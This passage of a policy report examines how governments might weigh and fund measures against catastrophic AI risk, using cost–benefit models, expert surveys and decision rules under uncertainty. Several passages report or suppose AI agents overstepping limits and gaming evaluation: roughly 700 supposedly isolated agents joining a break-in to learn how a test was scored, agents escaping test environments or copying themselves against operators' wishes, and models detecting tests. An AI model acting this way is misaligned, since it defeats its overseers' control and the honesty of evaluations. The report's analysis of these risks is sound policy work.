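| 0.001% | $3.4 billion | $340 million | $34 million |

A $100 billion programme is worth funding in half of these cases, but in the worst one it costs about 3,000 times what it is worth. The two hypothetical experts who put the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in 100 and one in a million would use roughly the top and bottom rows, so their disagreement changes the answer 10,000-fold. The official inputs matter far less. The range of official values of a statistical life changes the answer about threefold, and the choice of discount rate changes it less than twofold. A tenfold error in the programme's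 cost would also matter far less than the experts' disagreement.

The share of the risk that a programme removes deserves as much scrutiny as the probability of catastrophe, because that share can be zero. Even a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe does not justify funding a programme that does not reduce it.

### Working backwards from current budgets

Richard Posner, an American appeals court judge and law professor, made an early attempt to apply cost–benefit analysis to catastrophic risks in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He examined asteroids, climate change, bioterrorism and the remote possibility that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. He set aside superintelligent machines, which he thought would take decades of scientific advance to become a real threat. In *The Big One*, a review of the book for economists, Parson (2007) agreed that these dangers deserved more attention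 but found the method thin.

Posner's most useful idea was to calculate the probability that would justify current spending before estimating the actual one. He did this by dividing what governments spent on preventing a disaster by the loss it would cause. He put yearly spending on the asteroid danger at $4 million. A two-kilometre asteroid might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at $2 million per life. That spending would be about right if the yearly chance of such a strike were 1 in 800 million. The estimated chance was about 1 in 250,000, so Posner concluded that governments should spend more.

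Costs and benefits must be compared over the same period. *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner, 2006) gives the example of a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, or 2,500 a year on average. Warning systems would be worth their yearly cost, but moving most people away from the coast would not. Likewise, the $3.4 trillion in the worked calculation is the benefit of ten years of prevention, so it would justify spending up to $340 billion a year.

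Parson objected that Posner compared the whole budget with the whole loss instead of asking what the next dollar would achieve. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 1, the best budget equals the expected loss, as Posner's rule implies. If it is 0.1, the best budget is a tenth of the expected loss, and if spending does not reduce the risk, the best budget is zero. Posner's rule would also lead to overspending where a measure could remove a risk for much less than its expected loss.

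An appraiser can still work backwards from a budget to the reduction in risk that would justify it. Britain's £115 million for AI biosecurity and incidents involving AI agents would pay for itself if it cut the chance of everyone in the country dying by about one in 1.2 million. This calculation leaves out smaller disasters, which the programmes mainly aim to prevent.

### The interests of people alive today

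In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost–benefit analysis already justifies governments spending much more than they do now on preventing catastrophes. They say governments should not base their case on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, as some advocates of more spending do. Their reasons are that many voters do not think it a great loss if future people never exist, and that a government that took the argument seriously would have to impose extreme sacrifices on the living for tiny cuts in risk.

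In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of one over the next century at 10 per cent from AI, 5 per cent from nuclear war and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics. The combined chance is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

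Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures against all three dangers, costing at most $400 billion over a decade, and assume that it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Their sum then runs as follows:

- Each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 points, because at least five in nine people would die in a catastrophe.
- In a population of 330 million, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
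- At $7 million each, the low end of the transport department's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted for ten years at 7 per cent, it is $646 billion.

Americans alive today would receive about 80 per cent of the years of life saved, worth $517 billion, so the package passes a cost–benefit test even without counting later generations. Shulman and Thornley regard these assumptions as cautious. They think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that cut, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

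The result supports spending on pandemics more than spending on AI. AI accounts for over half of the estimated danger, but AI safety and governance take up at most $10 billion of the package. Most of the money would go on vaccines, protective equipment and monitoring for new diseases, which can be justified separately. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad happens about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, without any guesses about unprecedented events. Shulman and Thornley have no such record for AI. On their cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but only judgement supports the view that the money would achieve it.

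### How much of GDP?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) reached far larger sums for AI alone. He began with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. In response, the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's GDP through reduced economic activity. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that would be about 5 per cent of GDP annually. This figure does not account for how well the spending would work.

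His model makes that allowance explicit. A society chooses what share of its income, s, to spend on safety before a single moment of danger, after which it is either extinct or safe. The best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where η is the elasticity that Parson said Posner had left out, δ is the remaining risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, about 180 for an average American. In the main version, the starting risk is 1 per cent over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The model recommends spending 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent.

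Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including a starting risk anywhere from zero to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or the spending did little to reduce it. When he gave some weight to one future generation as large as the present one, this average rose to 18.4 per cent.

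These shares look too high, given Jones's starting VSL. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per American. That spending lowers each person's chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to value life in years of consumption but to count the ten years of spending as one. If all ten years count, the same equations give optimal spending of 15.8 per cent of GDP for a starting risk of 10 per cent, 8.3 per cent for a risk of 5 per cent, and nothing for a risk below about 2.4 per cent.

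Jones's conclusion therefore holds if the risk over the next decade is at least several per cent, as some experts believe. With a 1 per cent risk, it holds only if safety spending works considerably better than he assumed.

### Does money reduce the risk?

All these studies assume that a given sum buys a known cut in risk, and this is their weakest premise. Under Jones's main assumptions, the first $100 billion would lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 80,000, which is worth roughly $40 billion. Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures imply that the same money would reduce each American's risk of death by more than ten times as much. A $100 billion programme would therefore fail a cost–benefit test under Jones's assumptions but pass under Shulman and Thornley's, and neither study has data to show which is right.

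A highways department can estimate what a crash barrier achieves by counting deaths on similar roads with and without one. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophe, because none has happened. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine thousands of worlds like this one, differing in everything people are unsure about, and say it is plausible that their proposed measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000. The thought experiment explains what cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points means, but it is not evidence that the measures would do so. Jones lets the removable share of the risk vary from none to all of it.

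Researchers can test a single safeguard, such as monitoring that should catch an agent trying to leave its test environment. To estimate how much a better safeguard would reduce the chance of catastrophe, an appraiser would also need to know how often a system or an attacker would get as far as that safeguard, and what else would stop them if it failed.

Expert surveys do not fill the gap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, first without and then with practical measures to reduce them. They expected the measures to make every risk less severe, but still gave each one at least a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, and put dangerous AI capabilities at 12 per cent. The list includes unemployment and environmental harm, so many of these catastrophes would fall well short of mass death. The survey also cannot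 show whether a larger drop in expected severity means that experts think a risk is easier to reduce or that they thought it worse to begin with.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions another of Jones's assumptions, that a superintelligence would harm people if its goals differed from theirs. It argues that economists should first ask what such a system would gain by harming or helping people. If a superintelligence would often have reason to help, the risk is smaller and safety spending is worth less.

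A small budget can be justified even when it is uncertain which safeguards work. Spending a few million dollars to find out could change how a government spends billions later, and it would need only a tiny reduction in risk to break even. The same uncertainty is a good reason not to commit 8 per cent of GDP at the outset.

### Several catastrophes at once

If a country appraised each project separately and funded all those that passed, it could spend more than it could afford. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows why, using an example of two disasters, each of which will halve a society's consumption at a future date unless prevented. Preventing either one costs 35 per cent of consumption, both now and at that date. With a standard assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses value, people would give up 40 per cent of consumption to prevent one disaster while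 the other still threatened them, so each project passes its own test.

People would give up only 60 per cent, not 80, to prevent both disasters, because each further sacrifice hurts more as they become poorer. Once they have paid for one project, preventing the other disaster is worth 33 per cent of what they have left, which is less than the second project costs. They do best to prevent one disaster and accept the other. Preventing both would still be better than doing nothing, so an official who compared only those two options would wrongly choose to prevent both.

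Martin and Pindyck then applied the method to seven dangers, including a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, climate catastrophe and floods, but not AI, using figures they call rough. Preventing all seven would be worth more than it cost, yet the best choice was to prevent five and accept climate catastrophe and earthquakes. When they assumed greater risk aversion, preventing climate catastrophe became worthwhile, but preventing bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes was not. The choice of which dangers to prevent therefore depended on a judgement about risk aversion that no department would make when appraising a single project.

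Whether this matters for AI depends on the size of the budget. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.14 per cent of GDP a year, which is small enough for officials to appraise on its own. A programme on the scale Jones suggests would take money that the country might need for pandemics or defence, so a finance ministry would have to appraise it alongside those needs.

### What slowing AI would cost

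Governments could also reduce the risk by slowing AI development. This might do more than research, but it would delay the benefits of AI. Support for a slowdown has grown. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for companies to slow the most advanced work so that safety could catch up, and that the leaders of several rival companies backed him. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

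The worked calculation can include this cost. Suppose AI would add one percentage point a year to American growth, and a one-year pause lost that year's gain. Output would then be about 1 per cent lower in every later year, a loss of roughly $290 billion a year. Over 30 years, at a 3 per cent discount rate, this comes to about $5.7 trillion. To be worth it, the pause would have to cut the chance of everyone in the country dying by about 0.17 percentage points. That is a sixtieth of the risk for someone who puts it at 10 per cent, but someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent should reject the pause even if it removed the risk completely.

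AI might also save lives, for example by speeding up medical research, and a pause would delay those benefits too. About 3 million Americans die each year. A pause that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would prevent 340,000 expected deaths, so it would break even in lives if the lost year of medical progress would have prevented about 11 per cent of a year's deaths.

In slides for a later talk, Jones (2025) asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raised growth to 10 per cent a year. If satisfaction rises by the same amount each time income doubles, they should accept a risk of 33 per cent. If the benefit of extra income diminishes faster than that, as many economists assume, the figure drops to 2 per cent or less, because more consumption adds little to a rich person's life compared with what they would lose by dying. Under this second assumption,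 the figure rises to about 25 per cent if AI also halves death rates, because people would accept some risk of dying from AI in exchange for a lower risk of dying from causes such as cancer.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) are more cautious in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their model, growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year comes only if AI takes over decisions from people, and the AI may turn out not to share human goals. With the returns to consumption they think realistic, a planner acting for everyone would accept almost no chance of immediate extinction. If extinction were certain eventually, the planner would accept the faster growth only if people survived for at least about 196 years after the takeover. With the more generous assumption behind Jones's 33 per cent, 42 years would be enough.

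Growiec and Prettner also found that a lower discount rate can favour taking more risk. A planner who cares more about the distant future will accept a higher chance of immediate extinction, because the benefits of faster growth would last so long.

The value of a pause also depends on its timing. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan models an 18-month period in which AI advances at full speed and becomes steadily more dangerous, while safety researchers learn how to control it. A month's pause at the start raises the chance of getting through safely by about 12 per cent in relative terms, or about 29 per cent if companies move their computing power to safety research. The benefit shrinks the later the pause starts, and after about month 16 a pause does more harm than good, because people would spend the extra time living alongside a model that was already dangerous.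 Jones notes that some economists go further, arguing that it may be best to speed through a dangerous period because a richer society can afford more protection.

### Who pays and who benefits

Cutting the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points would prevent about 8 million expected deaths worldwide, of which about 4 per cent would be in the United States and less than 1 per cent in Britain. National appraisals count mainly domestic benefits, so each government has a reason to spend too little and hope that others will pay. A £200 billion programme that achieved this cut would fail a British cost–benefit test, because the benefit to Britain is £134 billion, even though the worldwide benefit would far exceed the cost.

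The problem is smaller for the United States, whose large population and high VSL can justify a good deal of safety research on the benefits to its own citizens alone. Shulman and Thornley suggest that the United States could also persuade other countries to share the cost. Under their cautious assumptions, a $1 trillion measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries.

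Countries can share the cost of research because any of them can use the results, but restraint is harder because one country's pause may achieve little if others carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that enforcement should be worldwide because anyone who built a superintelligence would endanger everyone. An appraiser in one country therefore cannot estimate the effect of a national pause without predicting what rival countries would do.

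Companies face the same incentives. An investor deciding whether to fund more AI capacity treats the overall danger as fixed because one investment barely changes it, even though all the investments together do change it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses this to explain why private returns on AI capacity exceed returns to society.

Self-interest can still lead to restraint if the danger is large enough. Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that each choose how fast to develop AI and would both lose all future profits in a disaster. Both race when the risk is low, but when it is high, the leader stops and waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. The companies in the model care only about profits, so any concern for the public would make restraint easier. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly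 argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Government spending on safety could therefore encourage companies either to wait or to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety research makes waiting more attractive, but a measure that only makes a disaster less likely at each stage could lead companies to race when they would otherwise have waited. An appraiser who ignored this reaction would overstate the measure's benefit.

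The potential gain from cooperation is large in existing models. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if two rivals race and 6.7 per cent if both keep to a two-year pause. These figures cannot go into an appraisal as they stand because the model assumes the level of danger.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their most advanced systems, because a company that breaks an agreement can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Paying for inspectors to see what each company is developing might therefore reduce the risk more than spending the same money on safety research, though nobody has estimated by how much.

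## Can such sums be used when nobody can defend the probability?

The probabilities in these calculations come from asking people for their opinions. Before using the answers, an appraiser has to check which disaster the researchers asked about, because the questions range from a $100 billion loss to human extinction.

### Where the numbers come from

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey that asked how far practical measures would help, also asked its 272 specialists to estimate the risks without new precautions. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5 per cent, followed by weapons and cyber attacks at 21 per cent. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026)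 that risks at that level would be considered intolerable in nuclear power or aviation.

In the survey, a harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. A loss of $100 billion is less than 1 per cent of what Covid-19 cost the United States. The researchers accept that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, so nobody can say how much of the 21.5 per cent refers to deaths, and multiplying it by the population would give a meaningless total.

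Adding the risks together would be wrong too, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong in both of the top two. If the 18 risks were instead independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent likely by 2030. The researchers describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

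The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* used a higher threshold for catastrophe, at least 10 million deaths. The institute surveyed 111 national security professionals between April and July 2026, and 40 per cent of them saw at least a 5 per cent chance of such a catastrophe by 2050. A third expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Of those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level they would accept, 61 per cent put the risk at or above that level. The respondents know how governments handle threats, but they are not a random sample of their profession. Some 93 per cent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the institute's partner was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

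The best-known estimates of extinction risk come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, spent months trying to persuade one another, but their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were still far apart at the end.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
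|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The choice of forecasters can decide whether a programme is funded. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' median implies a chance of about 0.4 per cent per decade, and the superforecasters' about 0.05 per cent. A programme that removed 1 per cent of the risk for the next ten years would then be worth about $130 billion to the United States on the experts' figure and $17 billion on the superforecasters'. If it cost $100 billion, it would pass a cost-benefit test only on the experts' figure. Both medians predate almost every AI system now in use.

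### The case against using them

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on such estimates. They think a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar events, as a car insurer does. Nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened, and the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide little evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Another way is to work from a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

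*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar distinction. It generally favours quantifying uncertainty, but argues that a 15 per cent p(doom) is a different kind of thing from the probability that a bridge will collapse.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimate of a very unlikely catastrophe is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. Judges would need about 100 million forecasts to tell confidently which forecaster was better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

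Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the top of her range. The estimates could also be too low for other reasons, but Narayanan and Kapoor set these aside because they put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI.

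Their political objection is that a state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They propose that governments adopt policies that do good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on the essay asked whether the policies should also do good if the risk is high. The question is fair because the original test rules out any measure that is worthwhile only if the danger is real.

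In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take powerful AI more seriously than a reader of the earlier essay might expect. They call advanced AI transformative and plan to measure its progress towards automating AI research, but they expect the pace of change in society to depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They also see a growing gap between AI's results on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced.

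They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they favour a broad range of defences and say that resilience "must become central". Governments can justify many of these defences without estimating the probability of extinction, because they also help in ordinary emergencies, but they offer little protection against an irreversible loss of control.

### Refusing to give a number

A government that declines to estimate the probability still has to decide what to fund. Suppose it turns down a $100 billion programme that would remove 1 per cent of the risk of AI killing all Americans in the next ten years. At $10 million per life, the programme is worth its cost if that risk is above about 0.3 per cent. Officials who reject it as poor value are acting as if the risk is lower, even if nobody has written a figure down. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026)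 argues more generally that policymakers "cannot avoid making assumptions about AI's future trajectory" but can state them openly enough for others to test.

This reply is correct, but the refusal implies only an upper limit on the probability, and that limit depends on how well officials think the programme would work. If they expect it to remove only 0.01 per cent of the risk, they can reject it while believing that the chance of catastrophe is almost 30 per cent.

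Tokson's *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) answers Narayanan and Kapoor. Tokson, a law professor, points out that governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. He adds that many existing laws would fail if the state could never act on beliefs that reasonable people reject. His appeal to expert opinion is weaker. He cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more, but the medians in the surveys RAND reviewed were 2 and 5 per cent, and the tournament's AI experts gave 3 per cent.

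Tokson also argues that forecasters can use precedents if they split the danger into three steps and estimate the chance of each: someone builds AI more capable than people, its goals conflict with human ones, and it then wipes people out. Each step has some precedent, such as machines that already beat people at particular tasks, AI systems that found harmful shortcuts, and the species that humans have driven to extinction. Splitting the problem shows where people disagree but may not narrow the disagreement. If reasonable estimates for each step run from 10 to 90 per cent, the combined probability runs from 0.1 to 73 per cent.

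METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in is evidence about the middle step because it shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale outside the limits people set. It does not show how often such incidents would grow into catastrophes, and METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

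### Asking for something other than a probability

Lohn would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the chance of rolling one is at least 17 per cent, which Lohn calls belief. At least two sides are blank, so the chance is at most 67 per cent, which he calls plausibility. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 33 per cent, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but a listener given only that number would not know that half the die was hidden.

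Estimates of AI risk can hide ignorance in the same way. In one study, a group of worried forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 and a group of sceptics gave 0.1 per cent. A forecaster who says 25 per cent may have weighed a good deal of evidence on each side, or she may have a little evidence for catastrophe, three times as much against it and no idea about everything else. Lohn shows that the two groups could agree about the evidence for catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it.

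Lohn admits that the method has its own problems. For example, two experts might be 15 and 20 per cent certain that a catastrophe will happen. If the analyst treats the remaining 85 and 80 per cent as ignorance, their combined belief is 32 per cent. If she treats them as certainty that it will not happen, the result is 3 or 4 per cent, depending on the formula. An appraiser would therefore get a range that reflects the uncertainty, but no single figure to multiply by.

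*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list all the relevant events for frontier AI, so the problem begins before anyone gives a probability. The paper proposes that people systematically invent plausible catastrophes and that analysts then assign losses and probabilities to them. Carpenter (2026) makes a similar proposal in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he thinks it should do the same for the most severe AI risks. Such exercises should improve loss estimates, because an analyst can work out what an imagined attack would destroy, but the analyst would still be guessing how often it would happen.

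### When the worst cases decide the answer

Even if officials agreed on the chance of moderately bad events, the total could depend on how extreme an event they were willing to count. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people. Each tenfold increase in the death toll might make a disaster 20 times less likely, or only five times less likely.

| Largest disaster counted | Expected deaths, if 20 times less likely at each step | Expected deaths, if five times less likely at each step |
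|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 100 | 100 |
| 100,000 deaths | 175 | 700 |
| 10 million deaths | 194 | 3,100 |
| 1 billion deaths | 198 | 12,700 |

In the middle column the total settles near 200, so officials can ignore the largest disasters without much error. In the last column each step adds twice as much as the one before, so the total depends on the cut-off. Both columns have a fat tail, meaning that extreme events become rarer more slowly than they would on a bell curve, but only the last column's tail is fat enough to keep the total growing.

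*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows why scarce data produce fat tails. If an analyst knows the exact spread of a bell curve, she can calculate that the chance of a result five standard deviations below the average is about one in 3.5 million. If she has to estimate the spread from ten measurements, she must allow for the possibility that the true spread is larger, and the chance rises to about one in 3,700. The gap shrinks as she takes more measurements, but it never disappears completely.

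Weitzman combined this with the usual assumption that each further loss hurts more as people get poorer. The probability of a disaster of scale s shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/s^m, where m rises with the amount of data and prior knowledge. The value to the victims of one more unit of consumption grows exponentially with s. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power of s, however large m is, so the expected value of that extra unit has no upper limit. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

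Weitzman made the answer finite by setting a floor on consumption, below which people die. He derived the floor from something like the value of a statistical life (VSL). If that value is 100 times yearly consumption, the analysis has to cover disasters that destroy 99 per cent of consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the analysis has to cover losses of 99.9 per cent. Weitzman did not know what value would be right for a whole civilisation, and nobody else does either. But he objected to treating small, imprecise probabilities as zero, as Britain's old risk assessments did when they dropped everything below a cut-off.

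Weitzman thought climate change more serious than the other possible catastrophes he listed, which included "runaway computer systems". He worried less about asteroids because scientists know the probability of a strike fairly well, which is not true of an AI catastrophe.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. If harm has no limit as consumption approaches zero, a society would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a strike were one in a number with a million zeros. In practice, societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinous. If extinction is treated as a very large but finite harm, the result is no longer infinite.

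Nordhaus also found that the expected loss is infinite only if the tail is extremely fat. In data on output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, declines of more than half were surprisingly common, at 1.1 per cent of country-years. But larger declines became rarer fast enough to keep the expected loss finite, unless people dislike risk about twice as much as Weitzman assumed. This is good evidence about wars and depressions but weak evidence about AI, because each of those countries could turn to a surviving outside world for trade and help.

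His most useful point for an appraiser is that the theorem does not determine which policy to choose. If no programme could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect the choice between programmes, however much they add to the expected loss. The case for an AI programme likewise depends on whether it would make the worst outcomes less likely, and by how much.

Nordhaus illustrates a test with building rules near an earthquake fault. Officials first plan for a once-a-century earthquake, then repeat the analysis with rarer ones. They can stop if the safe distance from the fault stays near 100 metres, but if it grows to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the extreme cases are driving the result. Someone appraising AI risk could do the same by counting only disasters of up to a million deaths, then up to 100 million, then including extinction.

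If officials count only people alive today and use an ordinary value of a statistical life, the loss in a cost–benefit analysis cannot be infinite, but the probability that everyone dies still determines the total. Nordhaus concluded in the published version, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), that no universal rule determines when cost–benefit analysis applies. Weitzman also favored judging case by case.

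### Four rules for choosing without one probability

Officials can compare policies without agreeing on a probability if they can say how each policy would turn out in different circumstances. The next table uses invented losses in arbitrary units. If AI proves dangerous and nobody acts, the loss is 100. Safeguards cost 2 and reduce that loss to 40. A pause costs 30 and prevents the loss. Under the last policy, the government spends 1 on testing AI systems and pauses only if the tests reveal a danger.

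| Policy | AI is not dangerous | AI is dangerous and tests show it | AI is dangerous and tests miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Safeguards | 2 | 42 | 42 |
| Pause now | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Pause if tests show danger | 1 | 31 | 101 |

In an ordinary expected-loss calculation, the best option depends on how likely a person thinks the danger is. If the chance of danger is 10 per cent and tests would catch it half the time, the expected losses are 10, 6, 30 and 7.5, so safeguards are best. If the chance is one in 100,000, carrying on is best. These two probabilities are roughly the ten-year chances implied by the two hypothetical experts' estimates.

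Tokson defends a precautionary strategy called maximin, which chooses the policy with the best worst case. The worst losses for the four policies are 100, 42, 30 and 101, so officials would pause now, which has the loss of 30. They would pause even if the chance of danger were one in a billion, which is why Tokson limits the strategy to "nontrivial" risks. But officials need at least a rough probability to decide which risks are trivial.

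The choice also depends on which possibilities they list. Suppose they add a column in which a rival country builds a dangerous system whatever this country does. Each policy then leads to the full loss of 100 on top of its own cost. Pausing now would lose 130, and the most cautious choice would be to carry on.

**Minimising the worst regret.** Regret is the difference between a policy's loss and the loss from the best policy in the same circumstances. Pausing has a regret of 30 if AI is harmless, and carrying on has a regret of 70 if AI is dangerous. The largest regrets for the four policies are 70, 12, 30 and 71, so officials would choose safeguards, which have the smallest. Adding the column about the rival country does not change the choice, because the policies there differ only in what they cost.

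This approach can still lead to odd choices because it considers only the largest regret. Officials could combine safeguards with testing, and pause if the tests found danger, for losses of 3, 33 and 43. They would reject this combination because its largest regret is 13, compared with 12 for safeguards alone. They would avoid an extra loss of 1 unit but give up a saving of 9 if the tests worked.

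In **robust decision making**, analysts test each policy under many sets of assumptions and look for one that does reasonably well in nearly all of them. In this example, they might vary the chance of danger from zero to 50 per cent and the share of dangers the tests catch from none to all. The expected loss from safeguards is never more than 6 units above that of the best policy under the same assumptions. Each of the other three policies is at least 29 units above the best for some set of assumptions. The range from zero to 50 per cent is itself a judgement, but people who disagree about the probability can often agree on a range that includes all their views.

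The analysts then look for whatever would make the chosen policy fail, which here is safeguards working poorly. If safeguards reduced the loss from 100 to only 90, they would cost more than they saved at a 10 per cent chance of danger. Officials could therefore see that research on how well safeguards work should come first, whatever they think about p(doom). The method also suits the storylines that RAND's researchers preferred to probabilities.

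Officials can decide in advance what they will do if tests find a particular capability, such as an agent copying itself and continuing to run against its operators' wishes. They can then agree on the plan even if they disagree about the probability of catastrophe. In the table, at a 10 per cent chance of danger, the triggered pause does better than safeguards if the tests catch at least 71 per cent of dangers. Researchers can study how reliable the tests are, but they cannot observe how often AI causes extinction.

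Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them. But they warn that good exam results do not show whether AI can replace workers, so a trigger should depend on realistic tasks. If the tests gave false alarms in one in ten harmless cases, the expected loss from the triggered pause would be at least 6.7, and safeguards would be better however well the tests caught real dangers. Missed dangers are a growing problem because leading models sometimes detect that they are being tested.

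The Federation of American Scientists recommends early-warning tests and asks whether, under any such plan, the evidence would arrive in time to change course. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, a government that needed ten months to turn a warning into an enforced pause would face models that could handle tasks four times as long by the time the pause took effect. It would have to set its trigger at a quarter of the task length it feared, or lower, and decide to pause while the models still looked manageable.

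## How is money actually divided between well-evidenced and speculative risks?

Governments set budgets every year, even when no one can defend an estimate of a risk's probability. Britain is spending £1.4 billion on building and repairing flood defences in 2026/27. It had planned to spend £60 million on the AI Security Institute that year, until the chancellor announced more in October. The government did not take either the flood defence figure or the original AI figure from its risk register.

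### From register to budget line in Britain

The Cabinet Office expects the department that owns a risk in the register to make sure that plans for prevention, response and recovery exist. The entry comes with no money, so the department must pay for the plans from its existing budget or ask the Treasury for more.

Departments mainly bid for money at spending reviews, held every few years, when the Treasury sets each department's limits for several years ahead. Each department then divides its settlement among its programmes and, every spring, asks Parliament to approve the year's spending through a document called the Main Estimate. Before starting a large project, it must also write a business case using the *Green Book*. A listed risk can therefore go unfunded because nobody bids for money to address it, the Treasury refuses, the department prefers something else or the project fails its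 appraisal.

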